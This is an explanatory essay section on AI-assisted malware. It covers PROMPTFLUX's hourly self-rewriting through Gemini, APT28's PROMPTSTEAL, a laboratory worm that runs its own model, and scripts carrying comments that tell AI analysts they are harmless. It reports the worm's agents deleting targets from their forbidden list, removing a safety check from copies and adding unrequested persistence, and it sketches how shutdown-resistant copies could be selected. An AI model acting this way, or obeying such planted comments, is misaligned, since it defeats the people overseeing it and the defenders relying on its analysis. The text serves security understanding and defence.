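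Most of the 12 were builds of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe was written partly with AI. Seven builds dated from the first six days of January 2025, a pace that Unit 42 took as a sign of AI assistance. Palo Alto's software still raised an alert for every build that ran.

These results come from a company that sells the products in question, and the data from customers' computers end in June 2025. The collection contained only files that somebody had already identified, so it left out any malware that nobody had noticed. But some of the 405 files merely used the name of an AI product as bait, so fewer than 405 were AI-written programs.

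Sophos examined 86 incidents from July 2025 to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. Its analysts separately found that an attacker had used an AI coding assistant to evade detection.

AI can also write a program for a single attack. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from an intrusion on 3 June. The script listed the users and computers on a Windows network. Signatures for known malware could not catch it because it was unique, but monitoring its behaviour still could. If an attacker uses a script once and discards it, no later versions inherit its advantage.

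### Malware that calls a model

GTG-20006's agents rebuilt the malware before victims received it. Malware can also contact a language model from the infected computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental script that does this.

PROMPTFLUX displayed a decoy installer and sent requests to Gemini, Google's language model, for code that antivirus software would not recognise. One version requested a complete rewrite of the script every hour. The new script had to keep the decoy, the Gemini access key and the instructions for the next rewrite. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

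A working version of PROMPTFLUX would have been a metamorphic program whose engine ran on Google's computers. In one version, however, the author had disabled the function that would replace the old script. In the form Google found, the program could not compromise a victim's computer. Google considered it still in development and disabled its associated accounts and other resources.

Frequent rewriting would also have risked introducing errors. If Gemini preserved everything the script needed 99 per cent of the time, only about 18 per cent of the scripts would still work after a week of hourly rewrites, because all 168 rewrites would have to succeed. A script that lost only its ability to request rewrites would stop accumulating errors and might outlast the others, as the clones did in Sperl's first long run. Google does not describe any step in which PROMPTFLUX tested its new versions,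 so selection would have come from scanners on victims' computers.

The Russian state-backed group APT28 used another program in Google's report, PROMPTSTEAL, in real attacks against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL sent prompts to a language model to generate commands for gathering documents and system information from the infected computer. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The model did not rewrite PROMPTSTEAL itself.

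Malware that depends on one AI service stops working properly if the provider cuts off access. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that CLOSEDQUORUM consults four models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, before choosing its next action. It can continue operating without one of them. Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, look for such programs with a framework called CAIRN. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they have published it for other defenders to use.

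By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' shift from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use. That use includes much besides rewriting malware, so the shift does not mean that programs like PROMPTFLUX had become common.

### A worm that carries a model

A worm that runs its own model does not need an AI company's service. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a prototype and tested it on an isolated network. They used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The worm could install the model on captured machines that had such a processor, and copies on other machines sent their queries to those machines.

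WannaCry relied on one Windows flaw, so patching that flaw stopped it. The prototype's model looked for weaknesses in each machine, planned an attack and revised the plan when it failed. The worm also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 virtual machines. On average it identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Only 44 per cent of attempts to gain administrator access succeeded, but other copies could try the same machine again. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, so it spread more slowly than the Internet Worm of 1988.

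The conditions made it easier for the copies to spread, because every machine had at least one known weakness and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. In the main runs, the copies also used models running on a shared pool of graphics processors instead of on captured machines. In a separate test, the researchers tried installing models on captured machines, which succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

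Guan and colleagues deliberately left out encryption, polymorphism and other features that would make their worm harder to detect or remove. Their results therefore show that a worm can adapt its attacks to different machines, but not how well it would survive a scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. Page (2026) reported in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that not every expert saw a reason to panic.

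| | PROMPTFLUX | The AI worm |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On Google's computers | On captured machines with suitable processors |
| What the model writes | New versions of the script | Attacks suited to each machine |
| What it demonstrated | A design for repeated rewriting, partly disabled | Spread to about 20 of 33 unprotected machines |
| Use in real attacks | None that Google had found by November 2025 | None known; tested only in a laboratory |

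### Copies that edited themselves

The researchers had not instructed the worm to change its own code, but it sometimes did. They had given it a list of machines it was not allowed to attack. At times, agents found this list and removed the address of their next intended target. Safeguards outside the virtual machines kept the worm contained.

In early experiments, the worm also had a safety check that stopped any copy running outside a virtual machine. The check malfunctioned on two operating systems and stopped copies it should have allowed. Several times, the agent that had made such a copy read the error message, found the check in the copy's files and deleted it, and the copy then started.

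This was functional variation that arose inside the worm, and it directly helped the worm reproduce. Unlike Flibi's mutations, the change was not random, and no person edited the file to make it. Later copies could inherit the change if the altered copy passed on its own files. But Guan and colleagues do not report whether altered copies left more descendants than unaltered ones, so their observations do not show that selection followed.

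Selection among copies would have had little time to act in any case. The runs averaged 5.1 generations in a week. At that rate, the 31,500 generations that preceded the citrate mutation in *E. coli* would take nearly 120 years. The agents adapted much faster because they could find the cause of a failure and correct it within a single generation.

### Malware written for AI analysts

Defenders also use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware contains text meant to mislead those models. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) studied 84 such samples for Cisco Talos. They belonged to four families and dated from January 2025 to July 2026.

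An analysis tool may extract the text from a file and give it to a model along with the analyst's question. If the model does not keep the two separate, it may follow an instruction the malware author put in the file. The earliest example of such malware, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In the opening comment, its author tells AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis, but the script contains no code for generating them.

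The comment has no effect when the script runs, so it is cryptic variation in the strict sense. It could still help the malware survive if an AI model reads it and classifies the file as harmless. In McElroy's terms, the AI model is the operator, and the comment makes the malware resemble a harmless script.

Over the following 15 months, the same comment turned up in nine other scripts from at least four authors. None of these scripts was a variant of FRUITSHELL, so the comment had passed between unrelated programs. Its spread does not show that it worked well. In Cisco Talos's tests, even the best techniques of this kind steered the result in the attacker's favour only about 35 per cent of the time.

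The text also has to be readable, so defenders can search for it. An ordinary signature scanner can detect malware by the same sentence that hides it from a careless AI analyst, and scripts that share such a sentence are easier to find than scripts with nothing in common.

### What faster rebuilding is worth

An invented example shows how much an attacker can gain from speed. Suppose that scanners detect each version of some malware D hours after its release. Its operators then need R hours to notice this and release a new version that scanners miss. Each cycle lasts D + R hours, and the malware is undetected for D of them, so the share of time it spends undetected is:

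D/(D + R)

If detection takes 24 hours and rebuilding takes 72, the malware is undetected for 24 hours out of 96, or 25 per cent of the time. If agents reduce rebuilding to one hour, the share rises to 96 per cent. Defenders can reduce it again by detecting new versions sooner:

| Time to detect | Time to rebuild | Time undetected | New versions per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 25% | 1.8 |
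| 24 hours | 1 hour | 96% | 6.7 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 84 |
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 8% | 155 |

The five minutes in the last row is roughly how long IBM's prototype took to analyse a sample. A real defender would also need time to find the sample and distribute the cure.

Once rebuilding is much faster than detection, further speed helps the attacker little. If detection still takes 24 hours, cutting the rebuilding time from one hour to six minutes raises the share only from 96 to 99.6 per cent. If both sides become ten times faster, the share stays the same, but defenders must handle ten times as many versions.

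The formula's main omission is behaviour-based detection. Rebuilding a program can remove a byte pattern, but the new version still has to steal passwords or copy documents. Suppose a behaviour monitor blocks 90 per cent of attacks, whichever version the attacker uses. Cutting the rebuilding time from 72 hours to one would then almost quadruple the share of attacks that get past both defences, from 2.5 to 9.6 per cent, but more than 90 per cent would still fail.

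The formula also assumes that every rebuild succeeds and that all scanners detect a version at the same moment. But each release gives analysts another sample, and they may find a family signature that covers future versions. Time undetected is an imperfect measure of what attackers achieve, because a spy who needs one hour to copy a mailbox may succeed even if scanners recognise the malware the next day.

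### Whose persistence?

In the GTG-20006 loop, it was the operators who wanted the malware to survive detection. They wanted to keep access to their targets, and the agents rebuilt the malware for that purpose. If the operators had abandoned the campaign, they would have had no reason to replace detected versions, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the malware would have persisted without the operators.

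*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people deploy from AI agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. In the second case, the aim would be the agent's own, but the agent could have acquired it during training, before any copies existed for scanners to select among. An agent's attempts to persist therefore don't by themselves show that removal has selected for persistence.

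Guan and colleagues saw agents take unrequested steps to persist in two runs of their worm. One agent registered its new copy with the operating system so that it would restart if someone stopped it. Another scheduled a task that relaunched the copy periodically. The researchers thought the agents had inferred these steps from the general objective they had been given, which was to keep a copy running.

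For selection to favour persistence in the program itself, several things would have to differ from the GTG-20006 loop:

- The program would have to copy itself, including whatever determines how it responds to removal.
- Copies would have to differ in that response and pass the difference on.
- Removal from real computers would have to decide which copies left descendants, without operators or their agents choosing the next version.

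Under these conditions, a program could come to persist against its operator's wishes, because a shutdown command could select for copies that don't respond to it. Suppose a worm has 10,000 copies, and a copying fault or a self-edit has disabled the shutdown command in ten of them. When the operator sends the command, the other 9,990 stop. If the remaining ten spread and their number doubles ten times, there will be 10,240 copies, none of which can be shut down with this command.

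The laboratory worm met some of the conditions for this. It copied itself, and its agents sometimes removed restrictions the researchers had built in. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a widely distributed worm with its own models might continue after its original attacker had gone, although isolating machines, revoking passwords and fixing security flaws would still block its spread. Testing for selection would require a contained experiment in which a scanner removed some copies. If edits that delayed removal became more common over generations because the copies carrying them left more descendants, selection would be favouring persistence in the worm itself.
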